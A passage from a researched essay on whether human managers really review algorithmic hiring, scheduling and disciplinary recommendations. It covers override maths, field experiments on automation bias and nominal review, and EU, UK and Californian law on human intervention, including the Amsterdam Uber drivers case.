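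| Wrong flags reversed | 60 (c = 60%) | 60 (c = 60%) |
| Right flags reversed | 45 (f = 5%) | 90 (f = 10%) |
| Correct decisions, up or down from 900 | 915 | 870 |
| Share of overrides that were right | 57% | 40% |

A firm that counted only the wrongful dismissals each reviewer prevented would rate the two reviewers equally, but one reverses correct flags five percentage points more often than the other. Because there are nine correct flags for every wrong one, that difference is enough to turn a net gain from overrides into a net loss.

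Dividing both sides of the condition by pf gives

c/f > (1 − p)/p

If software is right 90% of the time, a reviewer's overrides improve decisions overall only if the reviewer is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong flag as a right one. A careful reviewer who is 12 times as likely would improve decisions, while a hasty one who is only six times as likely would make them worse. If the software were right 70% of the time, the threshold would fall to just over twice as likely, and both reviewers would help a great deal.

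The last row of the table gives a simpler test. Overrides raise accuracy if more than half of them are right, and a firm can check that without knowing p. The check is easier than usual for dismissals, because a worker whom a manager spares stays on and the firm can see how he performs. Because of selective labels, the firm still can't see how the dismissed workers would have performed, but it would have dismissed them without the review too. The check can still mislead, because a worker who nearly lost his job may try unusually hard for a few months, and the manager who spared him may also write his next appraisal.

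A manager who reviews only the workers the program flags can prevent wrongful dismissals, but will not find those it should have flagged but didn't.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Accuracy treats a wrongful dismissal and a missed one as equally bad. Usually they aren't. A wrongful dismissal costs someone a living, and may cost the firm a legal claim and a good worker. A missed dismissal leaves the firm with a poor worker whom the program can flag again next quarter. If W is the cost of a wrongful dismissal and M the cost of a missed one, review is worthwhile, leaving aside the reviewer's time, when

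pcW > (1 − p)fM

The hasty reviewer prevents 60 wrongful dismissals and causes 90 missed ones, so she does more good than harm if the harm of a wrongful dismissal (W) is more than one and a half times that of a missed one (M). If W is three times M, the 100 wrongful dismissals that would happen without her do as much harm as 300 missed ones. Her review reduces the total harm to the equivalent of 210 missed dismissals, although it also lowers the number of correct decisions from 900 to 870.

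A missed dismissal can also be worse than a wrongful one. If the program flags forklift drivers who keep failing safety checks, missing a dismissal could kill somebody. If M were three times W, even the careful reviewer would do harm overall.

A wrongful dismissal mainly harms the worker, while keeping someone who should have been dismissed mainly harms the firm. A firm that considers only the harm to itself will therefore want fewer overrides than its workers do, even if both agree on every number in the table.

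These calculations do not show how real managers perform. The field evidence comes mostly from hiring, stock control and work allocation, where researchers can observe outcomes more easily than after a dismissal.

### Recruiters who overruled a test

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a major problem for these firms. Among recruits whose departures the researchers observed, half had left within 99 days, including several weeks of paid training. The firms adopted an online test, and an algorithm used the answers to rate each applicant green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the rating but could still hire whomever they preferred.

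Introducing the test increased the time recruits stayed by about 25%, so recruiters who had the test but could ignore it did considerably better than recruiters without it.

Hoffman and colleagues measured how often recruiters went against the ratings. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every better-rated applicant in the same pool who went unhired, then divided the total by the largest number possible in that pool. Suppose four greens and three yellows apply for two jobs, and the recruiter hires one of each. The yellow was hired ahead of three greens, which makes three exceptions. The maximum is eight, from hiring two yellows, so the exception rate is three-eighths, or 38%. In the real data, the rate averaged 22%.

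A high rate does not prove bad judgement. In Hoffman and colleagues' model, a recruiter's satisfaction with a hire is

U = (1 − k)a + kb

where a is the applicant's value to the firm, b is anything else that appeals to the recruiter, such as a shared hobby, and k is the weight the recruiter gives it. The recruiter has only a rough impression of a. Recruiters whose impressions are more accurate will make more exceptions, and so will recruiters with a higher k. Good information leads to better hires, though, and bias or misplaced confidence leads to worse ones. The researchers could therefore learn something about the reasons for exceptions from how long the recruits stayed.

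In a study of 445 recruiters and 91,000 hires, recruiters who made more exceptions to the algorithm's recommendations hired people who left sooner. An exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with stays about 6% shorter. A firm whose recruiters were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15% longer than one whose recruiters were all at the 90th. The six firms that supplied figures on output per hour showed no sign of a sizeable gain in output to offset the shorter stays.

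Rejected applicants were harder to study because nobody could see how long they would have stayed. Hoffman and colleagues partly got around this by finding applicants whom a recruiter had passed over one month and the firm had hired in a later one. Greens who had been passed over for a yellow stayed about 4% longer than that yellow, though the estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when a recruiter had picked a red. Greens passed over for that red stayed about 14% longer than the red did, and yellows about 12% longer.

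The study was not an experiment, and its data did not include job offers. A recruiter who hired a yellow-rated applicant only after every green-rated one had turned the job down would therefore seem to have made an exception. Rejected offers are less likely to explain the pattern, though, because it also held in pools with at least as many green-rated applicants as jobs. The finding compares recruiters who make many exceptions with those who make few, so it doesn't establish that a firm should ban exceptions altogether. Hoffman and colleagues warn that some managers do have valuable information.

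The findings on these recruiters also may not apply to a warehouse manager. The recruiters judged strangers, generally did not supervise them afterwards, and were filling jobs that people did alone. A line manager who has watched a picker for six months has much more soft information to weigh against the software's recommendation. Hoffman and colleagues cite Frederiksen, Kahn and Lange (2017), who found that managers' discretion over performance management was valuable in a high-skilled service profession. Hoffman and colleagues' own result gives good reason to distrust overrides based on an interview, but less reason to distrust those based on months of working together.

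### Which products to keep on the shelf

A retailer can run a test that no firm could run on its workers, by removing a product from one store and keeping it in another. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) study a seller of replacement car parts whose software flagged products for removal from particular stores. Merchants could overrule the software and keep the products. For each of about 4,400 products, the company followed the software in a randomly chosen 15% of stores and let the merchants decide in the rest.

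The merchant's role here is similar to that of a manager who can spare a worker flagged for dismissal. The company randomly followed the software in some stores, which removed the selective-labels problem by letting it observe the same product with and without the merchant's decision.

The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining ones. This is probably because the software has little sales history to learn from when a product is new but plenty when it is old, and merchants may be reluctant to let a familiar item go.

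The same reasoning applies only partly to people. When a picker is in his second week, the software has little data on him and his manager doesn't know much about him either. A manager's advantage over the software is probably greatest after a change that past data do not reflect, such as a new layout or a picker's return from an injury.

A later experiment in the same trade gave the opposite result. The *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* (*Management Science*, January 2026) summarises work by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at an American car parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that went into the inventory software raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little historical data or large suppliers.

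In the earlier experiment, merchants replaced the software's answer with their own, whereas in the later one they corrected its assumptions and left the calculation to the software. The two experiments involved different decisions, so this may not fully explain the difference in results. But eight experiments by Flicker (2025), also in the special issue, support this explanation. Flicker's method takes a forecast from managers, corrects it for known biases and calculates how much stock to order. It did better than both managers who chose the orders themselves and algorithms working without managers.

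In the warehouse, adjusting the input would mean letting the manager record that the conveyor was down for two hours, and the program would then propose no warning. She would supply the fact that only she knows without also having to decide, on a busy afternoon, how much leniency it justifies. This will not help when the formula has no place for the fact, such as the recent death of a picker's mother.

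### Rotas and caseloads

Scheduling is a more promising place for overrides, because a store manager often hears about a street closure or a school fair before any forecast reflects it. Kwon's Harvard dissertation, *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores* (2024), includes a study, written with Ananth Raman and Jorge Tamayo, of how managers can raise a store's labour productivity by overriding an AI tool that forecasts demand and schedules staff.

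In another chapter, Kwon and Raman argue that inconsistent schedules may help managers match staff to customers but can increase lateness and absence. A manager who moves someone's shift for the third time in a month may staff Saturday correctly but lose part of the benefit when that person arrives late the following week. A study that measured only Saturday's sales would therefore overstate the benefit of the override.

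Amazon warehouse managers repeatedly overrode a new AI system for assigning workers, according to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, which draws on a Business Insider report. Many thought the warehouse changed too quickly for the system to make good recommendations, and they distrusted it most when it might leave their own area short of people. They may have been right, but a manager who is responsible for one area's output also has a reason to keep spare pickers when the loading bay needs them more. Frequent overrides therefore don't show whether managers are acting on their knowledge of the warehouse or protecting their own figures.

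A field experiment in Peru better measures the value of managers' knowledge. For *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) worked with the country's environmental enforcement agency, where team leaders used to assign cases to legal analysts. For randomly chosen analysts, an algorithm drew up the list of cases instead, based on each case's complexity, its deadline and the time each stage should take. The experiment covered 1,405 cases and 95 analysts.

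Analysts who had lists from the algorithm were about five percentage points less likely to finish a case on time. Analysts finished about 40% of cases on time under the team leaders, so using the algorithm reduced the number of on-time cases by roughly one in eight. Fines and appeals did not differ detectably, which suggests that the team leaders had not gained speed by accepting worse work. The team leaders did better because they gave complex cases to experienced analysts. They knew which analysts wrote well and were reliable under pressure, which the agency's data did not record.

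The algorithm had an unusual handicap because the agency ran it before hiring 34 of the 104 analysts it planned for, so it assigned their lists without any data about them. More data would probably have narrowed the gap.

The experiment compared managers with software that replaced them, so it did not test overrides directly. It did test one way of combining the two, by giving a randomly chosen set of cases completion dates that the software suggested and analysts could ignore. The dates raised timely completion by about four points, mostly among cases that a manager had assigned. Ferreira and Cermeño León see this as support for hybrid designs, and note that letting managers override the software's recommendations might have produced different results from full automation.

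### From the 2024 meta-analysis to newer work

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

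Whether human overrides improved decisions depended heavily on whether the people or the AI were better at the task to begin with. In one experiment, on classifying bird pictures, people alone got 81% right, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone got 55% right, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. The people who were better than the AI apparently also knew when to ignore it, while those who were worse overrode it in the wrong cases.

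The hiring study fits the second pattern. Recruiters with the test outperformed recruiters without it, and would probably have done even better if those who overrode it most often had done so less. Supporters of hybrid management can accurately cite the first comparison, and critics can accurately cite the second.

AI models have improved a lot since mid-2023. Software now outperforms people much more often on tasks where both see the same information, so the average effect of adding a person may well be worse today. This weakens the case for managers' overrides less than it seems to, because a manager may have soft information that even a better model could not get from its data. Someone sorting bird pictures, by contrast, has only the picture, which the AI also has.

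The papers in the 2026 special issue include more work from real organisations. They do not add up to a new average, because the editors chose 39 papers from 319 submissions and did not pool their results. They are more useful for showing how much the result varies:

| Decision | What happened when people could depart from the software |
|---|---|
| Evaluating loan applications (Wang and colleagues, 2025) | People and algorithm together beat either alone in all four versions tested |
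| Rebalancing an investment portfolio (Bianchi and Brière, 2024) | Leaving the final decision to the investor cost very little compared with full automation |
| Advising on investments (Yang and colleagues, 2025) | A human adviser did not change the quality of the AI's advice, but clients trusted and followed it more |
| Setting hotel prices (Garcia and colleagues, 2025) | Managers had useful private information, but changed prices too seldom, and full automation would have earned more |

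In both the loan and hotel studies, people had information that the software lacked. The loan evaluators used it, while the hotel managers mostly left existing prices in place because changing them took effort. Such information can therefore improve decisions only if people act on it.

### Knowing when to disagree

People with useful information often use it badly. Balakrishnan and colleagues (2025), summarised in the *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, think the trouble is a habit they call naive advice weighting. A person combines her own estimate h with the software's estimate s to reach

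wh + (1 − w)s

and keeps the weight w about the same in every case. Suppose the software predicts that a picker will average 70 items an hour next month, and his manager expects 90. If she always splits the difference, she will say 80. When she knows that a broken conveyor held him back last month, 80 is too low and she should have trusted herself more. When she merely likes him, 80 is too high. She defers too much in the cases where she knows something and too little in the rest.

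In their three experiments, telling people which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem. This discloses less than explaining how the software reached its answer, and Green found that such explanations can lead people to trust wrong recommendations more. If a manager could see on her screen that a figure includes items picked and hours clocked but excludes stoppages, she would know to check for stoppages. She would also know which factors not to count twice. For example, if the program has already allowed for a picker being new, that is no reason to overrule it.

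Wang and colleagues found in the loan experiment that contradictions in the algorithm's output are another useful cue. The collaboration gained most when evaluators looked for them and overrode the algorithm there. A manager could do the same if a program rated a picker among the most accurate on the site but also proposed a warning for sending out wrong items. She wouldn't need to know which output was wrong to see that someone should check before the warning goes out.

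Managers also have to know how good their own judgement is. Dargnies and colleagues (2024) asked managers in an online experiment whether they wanted to leave hiring decisions to an algorithm. Many chose not to because they were overconfident in their own judgement. When the researchers told managers how well they had done at hiring, the share who delegated rose from 34% to 50%. INFORMS's *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (2026) describes a newer study in which the gains from working with AI depended on people's ability and on whether they understood their own strengths and limits.

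Managers rarely get that kind of feedback at work. De Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) use a mathematical model to show how someone making high-stakes decisions may never learn whether a machine makes them better than she does. Her own choices determine which outcomes she sees, and she is unwilling to try the machine's advice just to find out. The warehouse manager can at least follow up on the workers she spares. If eight of her last ten overrides ended in a dismissal a few months later anyway, she should be more hesitant to override again.

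In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2025), participants estimated Airbnb prices with the help of an algorithm. Those paid according to their results put in more effort and relied more on the algorithm than those paid a fixed amount. So a firm that rewards managers for good outcomes may see fewer overrides, but that would not mean the managers had stopped thinking about their decisions.

However, the reward has to depend on the right outcome. If the firm pays the warehouse manager for this month's output, she has a reason to keep a fast picker who bullies his colleagues and to let the program dismiss a slow one who trains all the recruits. Basing her pay partly on staff turnover and the progress of new staff would bring her interests closer to the firm's, though not necessarily to the pickers'.

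A firm that doubts its managers' judgement can restrict overrides without abolishing them. Hoffman and colleagues mention capping the number of exceptions, and cite theoretical work by Frankel (2017) on when a cap is the best policy. A cap encourages a manager to save her overrides for cases where she can point to a definite fact. It works less well when mistakes come in clusters. If she may overrule the program five times a quarter, and it would warn twelve pickers because their conveyor broke down, seven of them will still get a warning she knows is wrong.

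## Whether the human reviewer really decides

A manager who knows that a warning is wrong may still let it stand. Suppose warehouse software proposes 40 disciplinary warnings, and a manager approves them all before her shift ends. She may have examined every case and agreed. But she may instead have trusted the software's figures over what she saw herself, run out of time, had nothing to check the figures against, or decided that disagreeing was too risky. In any of those cases, the software effectively determined the outcome, even though she signed all 40 forms.

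A firm that wants its managers to really review an algorithm's recommendations has to know what is stopping them. Extra time, for example, will not help a manager who is afraid of her boss.

### Automation bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how far a biased AI could sway people who were choosing job applicants to interview. Their 528 participants were Americans recruited online, not professional recruiters. For each job, participants had four minutes to pick three of five applicants, all men. Two were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four résumés were about equally good. The fifth applicant was plainly unqualified. Participants chose once without help and then three times with advice from a simulated AI.

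The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as construction manager.

| Applicants the AI recommended | Estimated chance that a participant picked more white than non-white applicants |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 49% |
| One white, one non-white | 49% |
| Mostly white | 75% |
| Mostly non-white | 25% |
| Only white | 90% |
| Only non-white | 9% |

The AI's influence was nearly as strong for badly paid jobs. When the AI recommended only non-white applicants for a well-paid job, even participants who rated its advice as poor shifted heavily towards them. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), people may have recognised the most extreme bias, since they did not always follow it, but not strongly enough to cancel it out. The researchers argue in Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*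 that rules requiring a human in the loop do not deal with this problem, though they still want people involved for their flexibility and accountability.

The experiment is not a strict test of automation bias, because nothing in the résumés contradicted the advice. When four applicants are equally good, following the AI's recommendation is a reasonable way to choose between them. The harm appears only in the pattern across many choices, and each participant saw just one set of extreme recommendations. A warehouse manager has the same difficulty if her software is biased. She might notice that one picker's warning is wrong, but she is unlikely to notice that the program warns older pickers more often than their work justifies, so someone has to check the totals.

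Professionals in another experiment rejected the AI's advice much more often, but the AI's bias still affected their choices. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covered 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

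About a third of the professionals chose without AI help. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Even when an AI graded one applicant clearly above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice even when it is good, rather than automation bias. But the professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and the advice changed whom they favoured. Those who chose without AI advice favoured women, those advised by the fair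 AI favoured neither sex, and those advised by the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not remove bias over nationality.

The Commission's summaries give different impressions of this result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice", while EU Policy Lab (2025) stressed that they were just as likely to follow an AI that had not been designed to be fair as one that had. Both are accurate. Overseers followed the AI 55% of the time, which is close to chance, so it had little influence on any one choice. But that influence was always in the same direction, which was enough to reverse a fairly weak preference. A manager can therefore disagree with her software nearly half the time and still pass on its bias.

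It is hard to tell why the AI was so much more influential in the American experiment. The Europeans were professionals with money at stake, and they saw a grade for each of an applicant's characteristics. The Americans had to choose between equally good résumés, so they had less reason to resist the AI.

### Time and attention

If the warehouse manager spent ten minutes on each of the 40 warnings, she would need almost seven hours. A firm that gives her one hour has decided that she will not investigate most of them. But a manager with enough time may not use it, especially if the software is usually right.

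For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 applications each for a software engineering job. They had to pick out the applicants who were good at maths. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked alone or with one of three AI tools, and those with a tool knew how accurate it was. They earned their usual hourly rate plus a bonus for accuracy. The first 12 applications were practice with feedback, and the results come from the other 32.

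| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Correct decisions if the AI had decided alone | – | 75% | 85% | 100% |

Recruiters spent much less time on each application with the 85% accurate AI than with the 75% accurate one, and they followed its advice more often. Dell'Acqua compares them to drivers who fall asleep because the car seems to be driving itself. However, recruiters with the more accurate AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the difference in time seems to come from the less accurate AI making people look harder than usual.

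The experiment is weaker evidence that better software leads to worse decisions. The gap between 74% and 75% could easily be chance. On a second measure, which also accounted for recruiters' confidence, those with the less accurate AI did better, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that it would replicate. He notes that the instructions also described the better AI more favorably, so the accuracy figure may not have caused the difference. He also quotes a popular retelling in Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, in which recruiters with the better AI did worse than those with none, but the table does not show this.

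Collins sees the main lesson in the last row. The 85% accurate AI would have done far better alone, so the recruiters using it must have introduced many more errors than they corrected. Even recruiters with the perfect AI, who had read that it was almost always correct, went against it often enough to get 15% of cases wrong. Collins would remove people from simple prediction tasks such as this. The recruiters often overrode the software without looking long enough to do it well.

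Dell'Acqua also offers a mathematical model of why attention falls. The software's output gives the recruiter a probability P that an applicant is good. She can accept what it suggests, or check for herself at a cost C, which always reveals the right answer. With the value of a correct decision set at 1, she checks only if

C < P < 1 − C

If C is 0.1, she checks when the software leaves more than a 10% chance of a mistake. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, better software gives her less reason to check. She makes no mistakes if the software is useless, because she then checks everything, or if the software is never wrong. She makes some mistakes when the software's quality is in between.

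The recruiter in this model does the checking and is also harmed by any mistakes, whereas in a warehouse the manager does the checking and the picker is harmed. If a wrongful warning matters only a quarter as much to the manager as to the picker, the manager will not check until the chance of a mistake reaches 40%.

### Lack of information

Extra time does little to help a manager who has no further information to examine. If her screen shows only that a picker averaged 75 items an hour and the minimum is 80, she will learn nothing more by studying it for ten minutes. The participants in all three experiments were in nearly the same position, because they could not phone an applicant or ask a former employer.

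Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed 13 of the professionals after the experiment. These interviewees believed they could judge an applicant's particular situation and softer qualities better than an AI could, but the experiment had given them little chance to do so. They also complained that nobody told them whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well, and they wanted more guidance on when to override the AI.

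In a Danish study, the candidate lists that were fairest to both genders came from recruiters who looked at an AI's suggestions first and then searched for more candidates. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, analysed 58,765 vacancies handled between 2023 and 2025 by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, the AI proposed a list of candidates. The recruiter could look through it or skip it, and could then search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters working alone also produced fairer lists than the AI did.

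The recruiters chose when to use the AI, so the vacancies may have differed in ways that affected the result. The database also hid candidates' names, photos and gender, which would have made it harder to discriminate. Jobindex does not know who got the jobs, so it is unclear whether the fair lists were also lists of good candidates. Still, these recruiters could find people the AI had left out, whereas Wilson's participants had to choose from the five they were shown. The warehouse equivalent would be letting the manager open the conveyor's fault log and talk to the picker before deciding.

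### The risk of disagreeing

A manager may have the time and the facts and still approve a warning that she thinks is wrong, because of what could happen to her. Let q be the chance, in her view, that the software is wrong. Let B be the trouble she gets into for a mistaken override, and b the trouble for a mistaken approval. If she thinks only of herself, she will override when

q > B / (B + b)

If a mistaken override and a mistaken approval cause the reviewer equal trouble, she overrides whenever she thinks the software is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override is four times as bad for her, she has to be 80% sure the software is wrong. If nobody ever blames her for approving, a mistaken approval causes her no trouble (b is zero), so overriding is never in her interest. The moral crumple zone, in which an operator takes the blame for an automated system's failure, would raise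 b, but probably only after a scandal.

None of the three experiments varied what people stood to lose by disagreeing with the software, so they cannot show how strong this effect is. The European interviews suggest that loyalty can have the same effect as fear. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. When the company's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the company first.

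### Managers who decide what counts

Amazon warehouse workers describe managers who have considerable real authority and use it before the software's figures lead to any warning. *Fulfillment of the Work Games* (Cheon and Erickson, 2025) reports a two-year study (2020–2022) in which Cheon followed three online communities of workers and interviewed 16 people from 16 US warehouses.

Scanners record the time between items. After a gap of a few minutes, the system logs "time off task", and the worker has to explain it to a manager, who can clear it from the record. One worker said that more than two hours of it meant instant dismissal. The cause is often outside the worker's control. Scanners sometimes log people out, and one worker said a stopped conveyor counted against her, as with the picker whose line broke down for two hours.

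Cheon and Erickson call these managers "context probers" because they ask about the circumstances behind a strange number and correct the record if they accept the explanation. Supporters of hybrid management hope managers will use soft information this way, but these managers did so inconsistently. One interviewee said managers sometimes believed an explanation and at other times blamed the worker and gave a verbal warning. Another, whose work the system had recorded as an hour-long break, felt lucky to be on good terms with management. Managers could also edit the record of how people had spent their hours, and one worker said managers did this to hide hours that made their own results look bad.

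The researchers conclude that managers were "the only source of unpredictability" for workers, who couldn't know whether a manager would believe them. The tracking system was strict and often wrong, but workers could learn how it behaved and even exploit it. For example, a picker with a badly spread-out route could log out for five minutes and would probably get a better one.

A worker's protection seems to have depended partly on whether the manager liked him, which is a problem for supporters of human review. Still, the managers did decide which of the software's data counted, rather than signing whatever it produced as critics expect. Removing them would end the favouritism, but nobody could then clear the stopped conveyor from the worker's record. A firm might do better to keep the managers and write down which explanations they must accept, starting with any stoppage that appears in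 a fault log.

These accounts come only from workers active in online forums, and Cheon did not interview managers. A manager who rejected an explanation may have had good reason to. Workers are better placed to say whether they could predict the outcome than whether it was right.

### Remedies for nominal review

Managers could record their own judgement before they see the software's, as Green also suggests. It is mildly encouraging that Wilson's participants showed no racial preference when they chose without the AI, but they never judged the same applicants before and after seeing its advice. The European professionals stated which characteristics mattered to them before seeing any applicants, and the AI still shifted their choices. They had stated only general criteria, though, and a judgement about a particular person may be harder to shift. The Danish recruiters looked at the AI's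 list first and still produced the fairest results, so doing some independent work may matter more than doing it first.

In a warehouse, it is hard for a manager to judge a picker before seeing the software's recommendation, because she usually looks at his record only after the software has flagged him, and the flag is itself a recommendation. The firm could give her a batch of records that includes some unflagged pickers, along with the fault log, and ask which pickers deserve a warning.

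Another remedy is for the firm to add warnings it knows to be wrong to the caseload and see whether the manager catches them. This directly measures c, the share of wrong proposals she corrects. Dell'Acqua's experiment indirectly suggests that it would also keep her alert, since recruiters looked longer when they expected more mistakes. The firm has to withdraw any seeded warning she misses before it reaches a picker. It also needs many seeded warnings, because if she catches 12 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. That range is too wide to judge one manager, though it may be adequate for a whole site.

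A firm that records reasons should ask for a short one whether the manager approves the algorithm's recommendation or overrides it. Managers will be tempted to paste in the same sentence every time, so the reason should preferably include a fact that was not on the screen, such as what the worker said when the manager asked him. If the manager invents the conversation, the worker can at least contradict her.

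Protecting reviewers' time means limiting their caseloads as well as setting hours aside. Kaya and Bogers found that more deliberation by recruiters was associated with fairer lists. But in Dell'Acqua's experiment, the recruiters who spent 50% longer on each application were hardly more accurate than those working alone, and no more accurate than their AI. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers can use it to find out more about a case.

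Wilson and colleagues tested a form of training in which some participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status. The training appeared to make them about 13% more likely to choose applicants who did not fit racial stereotypes, but none of the detailed comparisons was statistically significant. This training would not help a manager notice that a program had counted a stoppage as working time.

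A firm also has to tell reviewers what to look for, as the European professionals asked. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for designing human oversight, gives the example of an AI that scores recorded job interviews. The firm writes down the system's purpose, inputs and risks, including discrimination against individuals and groups. A manager who has the facts can look for mistakes about individuals, but someone who sees all the decisions should check for group discrimination.

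### What an override rate can show

It is tempting to detect nominal review by counting overrides, which is cheap because the software already records them. The override rate is

r = pc + (1 − p)f

where p is again the share of proposals that are wrong and f the share of right ones that the manager reverses. A firm that knows only r cannot work out the other three. The table shows two managers who each review 1,000 proposed warnings and override 2% of them.

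| | Attentive manager, accurate software | Passive manager, poor software |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong proposals she reverses | 18 | 2 |
| Right proposals she reverses | 2 | 18 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 4 | 116 |

The passive manager reverses one warning in 50 more or less at random, perhaps because a picker happened to complain, and her dashboard figures look the same as her attentive colleague's.

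A high override rate does not prove real review either. The European professionals went against clear recommendations nearly half the time and still took on the AI's bias. A target for overrides would make matters worse, since a manager short of her quota could cancel a few warnings without reading them.

Override counts also miss what the Amazon workers described. If a manager clears a gap from a picker's record, the software may never propose a warning for her to override, so her decision isn't counted. A firm that wants to know who decides therefore also has to log changes to the data and who made them.

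The rate is more useful when combined with other evidence. The firm can use seeded errors to estimate c, and a second manager who investigates a random sample of cases from scratch can help estimate p and f. The firm can also check whether the rate changes when it should. For example, if the conveyor stops for two hours and the program proposes warnings for all twelve pickers on the line, a manager who approves them all either isn't reading them or isn't free to reject them.

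## What the law requires of a human reviewer

Lawmakers have mostly banned software from making certain decisions alone, or given workers a right to have a person review a decision. Few laws require employers to test their reviewers with planted errors or limit their caseloads. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. In 2024 the EU adopted the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who work through apps, and the AI Act, which has special rules for high-risk uses of AI, including many in staff management. California's SB 947 became law in September 2026.

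| Law | Decisions it covers | Who reviews | Reviewer's powers | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | A person acting for the company | To change the decision | Before the decision or, under some exceptions, on request |
| Platform Work Directive | Decisions about platform workers that software makes or supports | A human decides on suspensions and dismissals, and trained staff oversee the system | To override the software | Before a suspension or dismissal, and again if the worker asks |
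| AI Act | High-risk uses, such as hiring, dismissal and performance monitoring | Trained staff chosen by the employer | To disregard, override or stop the system | While the system is in use |
| SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal based mainly on software | A person acting for the employer | To reject output that is wrong or that nothing else supports | Before the employer relies on the output |

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

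Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Dismissal clearly qualifies, but a single formal warning may not.

A company can still automate such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) explains that a company relying on contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In those cases a human reviews the decision only after it is made, and only if the person asks.

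The word "solely" in Article 22 leaves a larger gap. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan because an algorithm recommended it. The bank could argue that the article does not apply because a person made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might cover a dismissal score that managers nearly always follow, although the case was not about employment.

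In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could use the contract exception even when a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier for a company to dismiss people by software and offer them a review afterwards.

The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, replaced its version of Article 22 in 2025. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), British law now allows solely automated decisions by default unless they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and a government minister can specify what "meaningful" covers. Critics say the new rules are ambiguous and encourage token involvement.

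### The Uber drivers in Amsterdam

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had to decide how much human involvement is enough. Uber had closed the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud and told them the decision was final. According to *Uber judgment*, an account of the case by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber said its software first looked for fraud using dozens of rules. Uber said two members of its risk team then made the decision, following protocols for considering facts beyond the software's output.

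On paper, this review was fairly thorough. The law firm De Clercq reports that both employees had to agree before Uber could close an account. Based on Uber's description, a lower court had found in 2021 that there had been "meaningful human intervention".

The appeal court disagreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not explained how its employees influenced the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the judgment, adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers whom the team had spoken to between a temporary block and a final decision. Uber had therefore not shown that its review was "much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost because Uber said it had interviewed that driver before closing the account, and nobody disputed this.

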